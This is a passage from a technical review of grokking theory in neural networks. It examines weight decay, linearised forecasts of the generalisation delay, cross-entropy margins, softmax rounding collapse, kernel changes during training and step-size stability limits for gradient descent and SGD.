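A balance of this kind may partly explain why κ is less than 1, meaning that V shrinks more slowly than it would under weight decay alone. For plain gradient descent in the balance, κ would equal the flat share of V, so the measured 0.24 would put about three quarters of V in the fit part. The correspondence is looser with AdamW because its rescaled gradient can leave the fit directions, but the balance could still counteract the decay of the weights that the training outputs depend on. This is untested.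 A test would split θ into its fit and flat parts during a run and compare the flat share with κ.

Truong and colleagues offer two explanations of their own. The first is that the nonzero floor of V biases the straight-line fit. This accounts for part of the gap, but after they allowed for the floor, the rates in twelve settings were still only 0.31 to 0.86 times 2ηλ. The second is that AdamW's gradient step has a roughly constant size and opposes the decay. This is compatible with the balance but doesn't identify which weights the gradient supports.

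In an appendix they also argue the opposite, that the gradient step helps to shrink the norm, so the rate should be at least 2ηλ. All the rates they measured are below 2ηλ. They cite Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, for the direction of the gradient step, but that paper found that the step makes the weights grow.

### Cross-entropy and solutions at infinity

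The balance takes a different form under cross-entropy, the loss used in these transformer experiments. The network outputs a score for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. The margin, now denoted m, is the correct answer's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other scores. The loss is then ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is positive for every finite margin.

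Data are separable if some setting of the parameters gives every training example the correct answer. If the model's outputs can be scaled up, then once it classifies every example correctly, scaling them up always lowers the loss further, so no finite setting of the parameters has zero loss. The gradient shrinks as the margins grow but never reaches zero.

In a model with a single parameter w that is itself the margin, gradient descent without weight decay follows dw/dt = 1/(1 + eʷ) in continuous time, so w grows approximately as ln t. At t = 1,000, the gradient has fallen to 0.001 and w is 6.9. The gradient remains small after that, but w still doubles by t = 1,000,000 and never converges.

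Weight decay stops the growth. With λ = 0.001, w settles at about 5.25, where the gradient balances the decay. But the curvature shrinks along with the gradient and is only 0.0052 at this point. The fit direction therefore relaxes at a rate of 0.0062, only six times faster than a flat direction. Making λ a thousand times smaller raises this ratio only to about 12. With squared loss and a curvature of 1, the ratio at λ = 0.001 was about 1,000. The fast fit and the slow drift are thus much less clearly separated near a cross-entropy equilibrium, so a forecast that assumes the fit directions have already settled is less reliable.

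Cross-entropy also limits how strongly the loss can resist weight decay. At a stationary point of plain gradient descent, ∇L = −λθ, and taking the product with θ gives λV = −θ·∇L. By Euler's identity, the right-hand side is D times the average over training examples of

Σⱼ qⱼ(f_correct − fⱼ),

where qⱼ is the probability of answer j and fⱼ its score. With 97 possible answers, this sum can't exceed about 2.6. It reaches that value when the correct score leads every other by 3.6, which gives the correct answer a probability of only 28%. At a probability of 99%, the sum is at most 0.09.

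So V can't stay above 2.6D/λ. For D = 1 and λ = 1, the limit is 2.6, whereas the main transformer's V levelled off near 470 under AdamW. This bound explains why plain stochastic gradient descent couldn't memorise at λ = 1, even though V shrinks at a rate of 2ηλ for most of such a run. At λ = 0.01 the limit would be 260, so a fair test of the law with plain gradient descent needs a λ of 0.01 or less.

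With AdamW, the constant ε determines where the margins stop growing. The gradients shrink roughly as e⁻ᵐ as the margin m grows. While the gradients are well above ε, AdamW takes nearly full steps and the margins keep growing. Once they fall below ε, the steps shrink and weight decay can balance them. Barron and colleagues conclude that the margins should settle near ln(1/ε), or about 18.4 for the usual ε of 10⁻⁸.

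They tested this on a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 31 with λ = 1, using a version of the loss that avoids rounding errors:

| ε | Predicted margin | Measured margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 17.9 |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.8 | 36.8 |

Without weight decay, the margins kept rising past these values. An expansion around the final equilibrium therefore has to include ε, which is not in any of the delay formulas so far.

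### Growth that only scales the outputs

Once a network answers every training example correctly, the easiest way to lower the cross-entropy is to multiply all its scores by a common factor greater than one. Prieto and colleagues call this naive loss minimisation. The scaling changes no answer on any input, so it can't improve accuracy on new data. If the outputs scale with a power of the parameters, moving the parameters in the direction of θ produces this scaling, and weight decay pulls them back along the same line.

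They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons and a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 113, without weight decay. After the networks had fitted their data, the updates aligned with this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers. Most of the movement in those layers therefore made the networks more confident.

To test whether this causes the delay, Prieto and colleagues removed the component of the gradient along θ and trained with what was left:

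θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(∇L − (θ·∇L/‖θ‖²)θ).

Networks trained this way generalised without first overfitting, and one reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. Each such step is perpendicular to θ, so by Pythagoras it can only increase V. A shrinking norm therefore can't have made the networks generalise.

For training with weight decay, they propose that scaling up the outputs at first lowers the loss by more than it raises the norm penalty. Eventually it no longer does, and only the other components of the gradient still make progress. On this account, the gradient remains important throughout the delay because its components in directions other than θ improve the predictions. An analysis that drops the gradient after memorisation also drops these components.

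**Rounding in the softmax.** Growing scores also cause a numerical problem. Most training quantities are stored as 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. To compute the softmax, standard code adds e⁻ᵐ to 1, where m is the margin. Once m exceeds about 16.6, the sum rounds to exactly 1. The computed loss and the gradient for the correct score are then zero, while the gradients for the wrong scores remain nonzero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

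In their runs without weight decay, generalisation stopped when the collapse began. With 64-bit numbers in the softmax, the collapse began later, and test accuracy rose further before stalling. On small training sets, it began before test accuracy had improved at all. Setting the correct answer's gradient to zero by hand stopped generalisation in much the same way, which supports the claim that the collapse causes generalisation to stop.

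They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. Networks that had remained overfitted now grokked without weight decay, even though their weight norm increased substantially. Some published failures to grok without weight decay may therefore be due to the computer's arithmetic rather than the training equations.

Squared loss does not cause such runaway growth, because outputs that overshoot their labels raise the loss. Prieto and colleagues suggest that this is why others observed grokking without weight decay in shallow networks trained with squared loss. In the same settings, networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise, so the choice of loss can't fully explain the grokking.

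Weight decay doesn't always prevent the collapse. With the usual ε, the equilibrium margin of 18.4 lies just above the rounding limit of 16.6, so a 32-bit run reaches the limit first. Barron and colleagues describe how the training loss then spikes. When all examples in a batch are past the limit, the gradients nearly vanish, AdamW's running average v decays, and weight decay slowly shrinks the parameters. This is about as close as AdamW gets to satisfying the small-gradient assumption. Then a few margins drop back below the limit and their gradients reappear. AdamW divides these gradients by the very small √v and takes a huge step, which causes the spike.

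Rewriting the gradient for the correct score as −e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) removed the spikes. This form avoids subtracting 1 from a number rounded to 1. On addition modulo 31 with λ = 1, the change raised average test accuracy from 94% to 100%. In a run without weight decay on a²+b² modulo 97, a single spike around step 1,250 cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while accuracy with the rewritten gradient continued to rise to 85%. A linear expansion at memorisation would not predict such a spike, because the spike depends on the number format and on the history stored in v.

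### Data at the edge of separability

A solution at infinity can also produce a long delay in a linear classifier with exact arithmetic and no weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2025) studies a model with output S·x + b, where S is a vector of d weights and b is a single bias. All N training points have the same label, for which a negative output is correct, and their inputs are random, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right rule is therefore to ignore x and always give a negative output, which requires b to become very negative relative to the length of S.

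The model can also fit the training points by using S if they are separable from the origin, meaning that some plane through the origin has all of them on one side. Large random datasets are almost certainly separable if d/N is above 1/2 and almost certainly not if it is below. Beck and colleagues prove that the model eventually generalises perfectly only when d/N is below 1/2. S then converges to a finite value while b goes to minus infinity. But as d/N approaches 1/2 from below, the final length of S grows without limit, and b takes longer to outgrow it.

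They capture this in one dimension with just two training points, x₁ = −1 and x₂ = δ, where δ = 1 − 2d/N measures the distance from the critical ratio. For δ > 0 the origin lies between the points, so no choice of S alone can classify both correctly. They replace cross-entropy with its exponential tail, which gives the loss

L = ½(e^(−S+b) + e^(δS+b)).

Increasing S lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

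S∞ = ln(1/δ)/(1 + δ),

which diverges as δ approaches zero. If σ is large, S moves σ² times faster than b, so it is already close to S∞ (in rescaled units) while b has barely changed. From then on b is roughly −ln(ηt/2), and the training loss falls as 1/(ηt). On new inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the expected loss is e^(b + S∞²/2). The test loss thus takes about

2 exp(S∞²/2)

times as long as the training loss to reach the same small value. The factor is roughly 100 at δ = 0.05 and 60,000 at δ = 0.01.

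The delay is shorter when measured by accuracy. Accuracy on new inputs reaches 95% when −b reaches 1.64 S∞, which takes about 180/η steps at δ = 0.05 and 3,400/η at δ = 0.01. The model classifies both training points correctly almost from the start.

The delay diverges only if d/N is close to 1/2 from below and σ is large. For moderate σ, S and b grow at comparable speeds, and plain gradient descent shows little delay. Beck and colleagues saw clear grokking even at σ = 1 when they used the Adam optimiser. They conjecture that grokking in general occurs near critical points like this one. For the transformer of Power and colleagues, they identify the critical point with the minimum fraction of training data needed for perfect generalisation, near which grokking is pronounced. They read this fraction off the published results and do not derive it.

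In this model, changing the loss threshold does not change the ratio between the two times. In a linear model with weight decay, if both losses share a threshold, changing it barely affects the difference between the times. Near a finite equilibrium, errors shrink by a constant factor per step. When the solution lies at infinity, progress slows in proportion to the time already spent, so the delay cannot be calculated from a decay rate measured at memorisation.

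## The assumption about the shape of the loss surface

The linear equations use a Jacobian measured at one point, so they stay accurate only if the fit directions and flat directions found there remain nearly the same wherever weight decay moves the parameters. A small gradient alone does not ensure this. It depends on how many directions are flat, how steeply the loss rises in the others, and how quickly both change as the parameters move. Cross-entropy has no zero-loss set to expand around, so the conditions below are for the squared loss.

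### Conditions on the surface

The Jacobian must have the same rank, or number of linearly independent rows, throughout the region that the parameters cross. If the rank drops somewhere, the loss becomes flat along a fit direction there, and weight decay can shrink a combination of weights that the loss had constrained.

The positive curvatures must also stay away from zero and well above λ. Otherwise, fast fitting and slow drift are not clearly separated. At a fitted point, the smallest positive curvature is σ₀², where σ₀ is the smallest positive singular value of J, which is the smallest factor by which J stretches any fit direction.

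The Morse–Bott condition is the geometric part of these requirements. It requires the zero-loss set to be a smooth surface and the loss to have positive curvature in every direction perpendicular to that surface. The flat directions are then exactly the tangent directions. The condition holds at any zero-loss point where the rows of J are linearly independent. The surface can still be curved, so the condition doesn't guarantee an accurate linear forecast.

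Accuracy also requires that the surface bends little over the distance travelled. Suppose J changes by at most L_J times the distance moved. Kim shows that after a move of length d, the projection onto the flat directions has changed by at most 2L_J d/σ₀. Since the projection cannot change by more than 1, this bound is uninformative once d exceeds σ₀/(2L_J). Kim's result is a version of a classical bound by Davis and Kahan, in which the rotation is at most a constant times the size of the disturbance divided by the gap between the two groups of eigenvalues. Amir (2026) uses the classical bound in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* to study how such subspaces rotate during training.

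The ratio L_J d/σ₀ also limits the force that the linear equations leave out. Once the gradient Jᵀr balances weight decay in the current fit directions, it has length λ‖θ_fit‖, so the residual vector r is at most λ‖θ_fit‖/σ₀ long. In the directions that were flat at the starting point, the gradient can then push with a force of at most

λ‖θ_fit‖ · L_J d/σ₀.

Weight decay pulls along the flat directions with a force of λ‖θ_flat‖. Both forces are proportional to λ, so weaker weight decay makes the parameters take longer to cover the same distance but doesn't make a forecast from a fixed Jacobian more accurate.

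### Why the standard theorem does not apply

The Hartman–Grobman theorem is the usual justification for linearising a system near an equilibrium, a point where the system stays put. If every eigenvalue of the linearised system has a nonzero real part, a continuous change of coordinates maps the true trajectories near the equilibrium to those of the linear system.

Without weight decay, every zero-loss point is an equilibrium with eigenvalues −hⱼ. Each flat direction contributes a zero eigenvalue, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the terms that linearisation drops can determine how the system behaves near the equilibrium. For example, if f(w) = w² and the label is 0, the loss is ½w⁴, which has no curvature at w = 0. The linear equation there is dw/dt = 0, which predicts no motion. The true equation is dw/dt = −2w³, which takes w from 1 to 0.1 in a time of about 25. If the cubic term had the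 opposite sign, w would grow without bound, but the linear equation would be the same.

This example violates the Morse–Bott condition because the direction is flat even though w = 0 is the only zero-loss point. When the condition holds, flat directions lead to other zero-loss points, and without weight decay nothing moves the parameters along them.

With weight decay, a zero-loss point away from the origin is no longer an equilibrium. In a linear model, the eigenvalues at the regularised equilibrium are −(hⱼ + λ) and −λ, so the theorem applies there. In a network, the residual term of the Hessian shifts the slow eigenvalues by an amount also of order λ. For f = w₁w₂ with label 1, the equilibrium is at w₁ = w₂ = √(1 − λ), where the residual is −λ. The residual term adds λ to the curvature along the flat direction (1, −1), so the parameters relax at rate 2λ along it. A calculation that keeps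 only the Jacobian term gives a rate of λ.

Even where the theorem applies, it can't determine how long a delay lasts, because it covers a neighbourhood of unknown size and its change of coordinates can alter the rates of growth and decay. For example, setting u = x|x| turns dx/dt = −x into du/dt = −2u.

### Singular points and kinks

A singular point is a parameter value at which the rows of J are not independent. Musat proves that for any fixed training inputs, almost every set of targets gives a zero-loss set with no singular points. The proof uses the map from the parameters to the training outputs. The zero-loss set contains a singular point exactly when the targets equal the outputs at some singular point. If the map is smooth enough, the Morse–Sard theorem implies that the outputs at singular points have zero volume in the space of targets. For f = w₁w₂, the only singular point is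 the origin, so only the label 0 gives a zero-loss set with a singular point. Changing the label from 0 to 0.01 turns the zero-loss set from two crossing axes into a smooth hyperbola.

"Smooth enough" here means having P − kN + 1 continuous derivatives, for P parameters and N examples with k outputs each. For Kim's modular-addition network, this number is 3,843. The network has a quadratic activation, so its outputs are polynomials in the parameters and have derivatives of every order.

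The theorem holds for "almost every" set of targets, which may not include the classification targets that most people use. These consist of zeros and ones, so there are finitely many such sets for a given number of examples. Together they have zero volume too, so the theorem cannot rule out that a particular one is bad. For a specific network, one can compute the rank instead. Kim found full rank after memorisation with a cutoff of either 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵ for a zero singular value. Full rank at one point also implies full rank nearby, but only up to a distance of about σ₀/L_J.

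The theorem also permits points that are almost singular, and weight decay can lead to them. On the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 0.01, the positive curvature is w₁² + w₂², which is V, so it falls as the norm shrinks. It is about 1 at (1, 0.01) and only 0.02 at (0.1, 0.1), the point nearest to the origin. With λ = 0.001, the fit direction relaxes about 1,000 times faster than the flat one at first, but only nine times faster at the regularised equilibrium. A measurement at memorisation would therefore greatly overstate the later separation of the two timescales.

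ReLU networks are not smooth. For each training example, each hidden unit switches on or off at a boundary in parameter space, where the loss has a kink. Musat points out that these kinks have zero volume, but a path can still cross them. One of Musat's networks, with 512 hidden units and roughly 490 training pairs, has about 250,000 of these boundaries.

When a unit switches on, the outputs change continuously, but the derivatives with respect to its incoming weights jump from zero to values proportional to its outgoing weights. The fit directions can therefore jump too. Pracher and colleagues apply their equations between crossings and join the pieces. This keeps the equations valid along a known path, but forecasting the path would also require predicting the crossings.

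A kink in the loss surface does not invalidate the linearised analysis if the drift never reaches it. If the two-weight addition model passes its output through a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.1, the loss has a kink along w₁ + w₂ = 0, well away from the zero-loss line w₁ + w₂ = 2. Musat trained a model of this kind, and it still grokked.

### A curved set of solutions

Musat uses the loss (y − x²)² to show that the gradient becomes perpendicular to the zero-loss set as the parameters approach it. We can use the same loss to show how a linear forecast fails. Its parameters are x and y, and its zero-loss set is the parabola y = x². The Jacobian of y − x² is (−2x, 1), which is never zero, so its rank is constant. The curvature across the parabola is 2(1 + 4x²), which is at least 2. The Morse–Bott condition therefore holds everywhere, and for small λ the two timescales are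 well separated.

Suppose training has reached the zero-loss point (2, 4). The flat direction there is (1, 4). If the Jacobian stayed fixed, weight decay would move the parameters along the tangent line to the point nearest the origin:

x = 0.941 + 1.059e^(−λt), y = −0.235 + 4.235e^(−λt).

The forecast endpoint is (0.94, −0.24). It isn't on the parabola, and its loss is 1.26.

On the true slow path, the parameters stay on the parabola and weight decay acts only along the current tangent, (1, 2x). This gives

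dx/dt = −λ(x + 2x³)/(1 + 4x²),

which has the solution x√(1 + 2x²) = 6e^(−λt). The path ends at (0, 0), where the loss is zero.

| Time, in units of 1/λ | True slow path | Tangent forecast | Loss at the forecast point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | 0 |
| 0.1 | (1.90, 3.60) | (1.90, 3.60) | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | (1.53, 2.34) | (1.58, 2.33) | 0.03 |
| 1 | (1.15, 1.33) | (1.33, 1.32) | 0.20 |
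| 2 | (0.61, 0.38) | (1.08, 0.34) | 0.70 |
| 3 | (0.28, 0.08) | (0.99, −0.02) | 1.02 |
| No limit | (0, 0) | (0.94, −0.24) | 1.26 |

Both paths start with the same velocity, λ(−1.06, −4.24), and are hard to tell apart until the parameters have covered about a tenth of the distance. By the end, the flat direction has turned by 76°. Kim's bound on the rotation is informative up to a distance of about 0.7 from the starting point, roughly a sixth of the way to the origin.

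Reducing λ would not help. The predicted and true positions both depend only on λt, so with λ a hundred times smaller, the forecast would make the same errors, a hundred times later. Following the true path requires recomputing the tangent along the way, as in the limit theorem for curved sets in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*.

### How far the error bounds reach

Real networks have too many parameters to do this kind of calculation by hand, so papers on grokking rely on general error bounds. In March, Truong and colleagues started from Taylor's theorem. If the second derivatives of an output have size at most B, the error of the tangent model at distance d is at most ½Bd². This bound is useful only if B is small. They cite results on wide networks that B is of order 1/√m for width m, as long as the parameters stay within a distance C/√m of the memorised solution, where C is a constant.

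The parameters in their experiments move much further than this suggests. In the main runs, V fell from about 3,900 to 300, so the length of the parameter vector fell from 62 to 17. The parameters must therefore have moved a distance of at least 45, whatever the direction. With m = 128, the ball contains a displacement of 45 only if C is at least 510, and widening the network would make the ball smaller.

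Truong and colleagues then derive the condition that the width m must be much larger than the log norm ratio divided by ηλ. For their settings, m would have to be far more than 2,000, but the experiments use 128. Meeting the condition still wouldn't be enough, because its derivation applies the bound on B to the whole trajectory, and that bound holds only inside the shrinking ball.

The derivation also compares the Taylor error with the first-order change in the outputs, which it assumes grows in proportion to distance. For the training outputs, this assumption is wrong in the flat directions, which are the ones that matter. Moving in a flat direction doesn't change these outputs to first order, so the Taylor error is the whole change. For example, moving along the parabola's tangent line changes y − x² by exactly −(Δx)², where Δx is the change in x.

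Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the network is too narrow and defend the approximation in three ways. They note, correctly, that the width condition is sufficient but not necessary. They argue that small gradients after memorisation tighten the bound, but as noted earlier, small loss gradients do not limit the second derivatives of the outputs. Their third argument, which they consider decisive, is that an exponential curve fits V with R² (the share of the variation that the fit explains) above 0.999 in all 293 runs.

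Their own tables contradict that figure, with three of the ten main runs below 0.999 and the 20 multiplication runs averaging 0.992. The fits to the main runs also have a free asymptote, which makes a close match easier. When Truong and colleagues fitted straight lines to ln V in May, the median R² was 0.97, even after they kept only the 39 fits with an R² above 0.9.

Even a perfect fit would not support the approximation, as the parabola shows. On its true slow path, V falls from 20 to 0.083 by time 3/λ. A straight line fitted to ln V at half-unit intervals over this period has an R² of 0.9999 and a slope of −1.82λ, so the decay is almost exactly exponential. Yet the tangent forecast for V at time 3/λ is 0.99, about twelve times too high.

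In May, Truong and colleagues instead assumed that the Hessian is roughly constant over a region containing the whole path from memorisation to the final solution. They use this assumption to justify the tangent model for both training and validation inputs. But at a fitted point with squared loss, the Hessian is JᵀJ for the training data alone, so it contains no information about how the Jacobian changes on validation inputs. They also trained their networks with cross-entropy, for which the curvature depends on confidence as well as the Jacobian. When the margin on an example grows from 5 to 10, the curvature it contributes falls by a factor of nearly 150, even if the Jacobian stays fixed.

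Kim's bound for networks is more careful, and it states its own limits. It uses an expansion around the regularised equilibrium and the population-visible flat directions at that point. Let ζ be the component of the displacement along these directions, and let δ be the largest distance from the equilibrium during the period considered. In continuous time, for plain gradient descent whose fit directions have settled, the upper bound is

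‖ζ(t)‖ ≤ e^(−(λ − C)t) ‖ζ(0)‖ + F/(λ − C).

The lower bound has λ + C in place of λ − C and subtracts the last term instead of adding it. C is of order δ times the sum of λ, L_J/σ₀ and two constants that measure the second-order errors of the tangent model on the training data and on the population. F is of order δ² times the first of these two constants, plus a term of order λ². F/(λ − C) is an error floor. Once ζ has shrunk to about that size, the theory does not determine whether it keeps decaying.

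The upper bound guarantees decay only if C is smaller than λ, which requires δ to be at most of order λ. A memorised solution is usually much further from the equilibrium than that, and reducing λ doesn't bring it closer. The bound therefore covers the final approach to equilibrium but not the delay. A sharper proof might allow a larger distance, because the force that a fixed Jacobian leaves out is proportional to λ. By the comparison of forces above, the distance would then only have to be small compared with σ₀/L_J, whatever the value of λ.

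Translating the bound into a test loss adds another error, which grows with the prediction error on new data at the expansion point. This favours Kim's choice to expand around the equilibrium, provided the equilibrium generalises. At a memorised solution, the residuals are almost zero on the training data but large on new data. These large residuals multiply the second derivatives of the outputs, so the curvature of the test loss can be quite different from what the Jacobian alone implies.

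### Kim's test on modular addition

To test the theory outside linear models, Kim used the modulo-17 network described earlier, which has two layers, a width of 128 and a quadratic activation. Kim kept the settings close to the theory by using squared loss, full-batch heavy-ball updates and coupled weight decay, with η = 0.2, λ = 0.0003 and β = 0.9. Initial weights five times the standard size made the network memorise first. Its test accuracy ended between 96% and 99%. All results come from one random seed.

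Kim repeated the run for 27 combinations of three step sizes, three values of λ and three of β, all with the same data split and initial weights. On logarithmic axes, the step at which test accuracy first reached 90% had a slope of 1.01 against (1 − β)/(ηλ), where the delay law predicts 1. The fit excludes runs that didn't reach 90% within the step limit. Kim calls this step count a delay, although it is counted from the start of training. In the main run, this makes a difference of only about 4%.

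This confirms that weight decay sets the pace, including the effect of momentum. It doesn't test whether the Jacobian stays fixed, because on the parabola the time to reach any given point is also exactly proportional to 1/λ, despite the 76° turn. Pracher and colleagues make the same point about timing in general. They trained a grid of 84 × 90 networks on addition modulo 23 with different step sizes and weight decay. Among the runs that grokked, the step at which held-out accuracy first reached 10% scaled with 1/(ηλ), as their theory predicts, even though in that theory the delay comes from a changing kernel.

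**Rate of the final decline.** Late in the main run, the test loss approached its plateau at a rate of 0.00045 per step, 25% below the predicted rate of 0.0006. The linear theory also allows double the predicted rate, 0.0012, and the measured rate is less than half of that. Kim compares the measurement with the single rate, which is the generic case, but we would need the gradient of the population loss at the equilibrium to know which rate should apply. A network can also deviate from the predicted rate for the reason seen in f = w₁w₂, where the residuals alone double the final rate.

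The most direct test is the one mentioned earlier, in which Kim tracked the component along the population-visible flat directions of step 2,000. In a linear model, this component would shrink at 0.0006 per step and cause the decline in test loss. But it shrank several times more slowly than the excess test loss did, so the close match in rates is not evidence for the fixed-Jacobian mechanism.

Kim's explanation, that the Jacobian rotates during grokking, is plausible. As it rotates, weights that were in flat directions at step 2,000 can come to lie partly in fit directions, where the loss gradient counteracts weight decay. The test does depart from the theorem, which fixes the directions at the final equilibrium. The experiment fixed them much earlier, as anyone making a forecast at memorisation has to.

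### Measurements of the kernel during grokking

Pracher and colleagues explain why the kernel K = JJᵀ should keep changing after memorisation. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, they derive

dK/dt = −K⁽²⁾r − 2λK,

where r is the vector of residuals and K⁽²⁾ describes how the kernel responds to each residual. Weight decay leaves residuals proportional to λ, so both terms are of order λ while the kernel is not yet in balance. The kernel therefore changes over times of about 1/λ, just like the drift in the flat directions. It has no reason to stay still while the drift takes place.

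They measured this in a network of the same kind trained on half of the pairs for addition modulo 97. They took the kernel entries for the correct answers, averaged them by label and normalised the resulting 97 × 97 matrix to remove changes in overall scale. A periodic pattern strengthened between steps 3,000 and 20,000, and training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time. The leading eigenvectors became waves across the labels, the structure needed for modular addition.

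Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, made a second measurement on a network almost identical in design to Kim's. It had 512 hidden units and a quadratic activation, and was trained on addition modulo 29 with squared loss and AdamW. After training, two blocks of 56 kernel eigenvectors each stood out. The first block matched waves in each of the two input numbers separately, and already did so at initialisation. The second matched waves in their sum and difference. Its overlap with the 28 waves in the sum was 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors.

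The overlap of the second block with the sum waves was small at the start of training. It rose smoothly until about the end of the grokking transition, and fastest near the start of that transition. If this timing is typical, the kernel changes most during the period when it must stay constant for a forecast of the delay to work. Lin reports detailed curves for a single run but found similar results with other seeds and moduli. Alignment also changed during training in a one-layer transformer.

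Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, examined whether the change is sudden. They split each network into its final linear layer and everything before it. The derivatives of the outputs with respect to the final layer's weights are the features that the earlier layers compute, so any change in those features changes the Jacobian. On modular addition, permutation composition and sparse parity, the features improved slowly and continuously, including before test accuracy began to rise. Chou and colleagues present this as a correction to the idea that networks switch abruptly from fixed features to feature learning. A gradual change is easier to handle with linearised analysis than a sudden one, since a linearisation could remain accurate for a short stretch. But no single Jacobian would remain accurate for a long period after memorisation.

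Grokking can occur without a changing Jacobian. Amir constructs a family of classifiers with fixed features in which the delay grows without limit while the rise in accuracy becomes arbitrarily abrupt. The delay occurs because the model learns some components of the task faster than others. One therefore can't tell from a grokking curve whether the Jacobian has changed, and has to measure it.

The kernel measurements are also only indirect evidence for a forecast, which depends on the fit directions. The eigenvectors of JJᵀ describe patterns in the outputs, whereas the fit directions are combinations of parameters, spanned by the rows of J. Replacing the rows of J with linearly independent combinations of themselves can change the kernel completely without moving the fit directions. Rotating all the rows together in parameter space can move the fit directions without changing the kernel.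 A direct test would compute the angles between the fit directions at memorisation and those at later steps. Kim's frozen component depends on the directions in parameter space, so it is more relevant evidence than the kernel measurements.

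## Finite step sizes and gradient noise

The forecasts so far assume that the fit directions settle soon after memorisation. These directions may never settle if the step size is too large or the gradients are noisy. A second use of linearisation is therefore to predict whether training can stay near a fitted solution.

### The largest stable step

Without weight decay, each step of gradient descent near a zero-loss point multiplies the displacement in a fit direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh. The displacement shrinks only if

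ηh < 2.

The largest curvature, or sharpness S, sets the strictest limit on the step size, η < 2/S. In the two-weight addition model, the curvature h is 2, so the step size must be below 1. At η = 0.9, each step multiplies the error by −0.8, so the sum of the weights overshoots its target every time but still converges. At η = 1.1, the multiplier is −1.2, and an error of 0.01 grows to 1 in about 25 steps.

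Weight decay replaces h with h + λ. For heavy-ball momentum with coupled weight decay, Kim derives the condition η(h + λ) < 2(1 + β), so β = 0.9 nearly doubles the largest stable step.

In plain gradient descent, a fit direction relaxes faster than a flat one only if η(h + 2λ) < 2. Stability alone doesn't guarantee this. When the step size is just below the stability limit, the displacement along the fit direction changes sign at every step and hardly shrinks, so it can take longer to settle than the displacement along flat directions.

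The limit also restricts where on the zero-loss set training can end. For f = w₁w₂ with label 1, the set is the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1 and the sharpness on it is w₁² + w₂². At η = 0.5 the limit is 4, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1), where the sharpness is 2, but not at (2, 0.5), where it is 4.25.

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, measured the sharpness of networks that full-batch gradient descent had trained to a loss below 0.0001 on two sets of 1,000 images:

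| Step size η | Limit 2/η | Sharpness, FashionMNIST | Sharpness, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

No network exceeded the limit, as the theory requires. But the theory doesn't explain why nearly all the networks ended so close to it when much flatter solutions existed.

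### Noise that vanishes at the solution

The training loss is an average over n examples, and SGD computes each gradient on a random batch of them. At a zero-loss point, the squared loss of every example has zero gradient, so SGD stays there if it starts exactly there. If it starts nearby, it may still move away, because the examples can differ in curvature.

Suppose there is one parameter, at a distance x from the solution, and example i has curvature aᵢ. A step on that example alone multiplies x by 1 − ηaᵢ. If the curvatures have mean a and standard deviation s, the average of x² is multiplied at each step by

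(1 − ηa)² + η²s².

This must be at most 1 for x to stay bounded in mean square, so η can be at most 2a/(a² + s²). Without variation between examples (s = 0), the limit is 2/a, as for gradient descent, and any variation lowers it. The noise is zero at the solution and grows in proportion to the displacement x, so moving closer to the solution doesn't reduce the noise relative to x.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two examples whose average loss has minima at 0 and 1. At 0 both examples have curvature 2. At 1 their curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8, which also average 2, with s = 1.8. Gradient descent with η = 0.7 converges to either minimum, multiplying the displacement by −0.4 at each step. Under single-sample SGD, the mean squared displacement is multiplied at each step by 0.16 near 0 and by 1.75 near 1. In their simulations, SGD started next to 1 always escaped and ended at 0.

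Drawing batches of B examples without replacement multiplies s² by p = (n − B)/(B(n − 1)), which is about 1/B when the dataset is much larger than the batch. Wu and colleagues also derived a sufficient condition for several parameters. It implies two simpler limits, a sharpness of at most 2/η and a variation between examples of at most about √B/η.

They tested these limits by training a network on FashionMNIST with full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.1, then switching to SGD with the same step size. The variation was 45, above the limits of 10 for batches of 1 and 20 for batches of 4. In both cases SGD left the solution, which had a test accuracy of 80.0%, and found another, with accuracies of 80.7% and 80.4% respectively. On a version of the data with some random labels, the variation was 52, below the limit of about 100 for batches of 100, and SGD with that batch size stayed at the solution.

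**The exact threshold.** For many parameters, Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, found the condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Let M be the matrix of average products of displacements, E[(θ − θ*)(θ − θ*)ᵀ], and let Hᵢ be the Hessian of example i. One step of linearised SGD changes M to

M − 2ηC(M) + η²D(M),

where C(M) = ½(HM + MH), and D(M) is (1 − p)HMH plus p times the average of HᵢMHᵢ over the examples. The largest stable step is 2/μ, where μ is the largest eigenvalue of C⁻¹D (with C inverted only where it is not zero). With one parameter, this gives 2a/(a² + ps²).

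Computing μ is rarely practical. For Kim's modular-addition network, M has about 43 million entries, and C and D act on all of them. Any trial matrix M gives an upper limit on the stable step, however. With M as the identity and batches of one, the limit for the squared loss with one output implies

Tr H ≤ 2/η.

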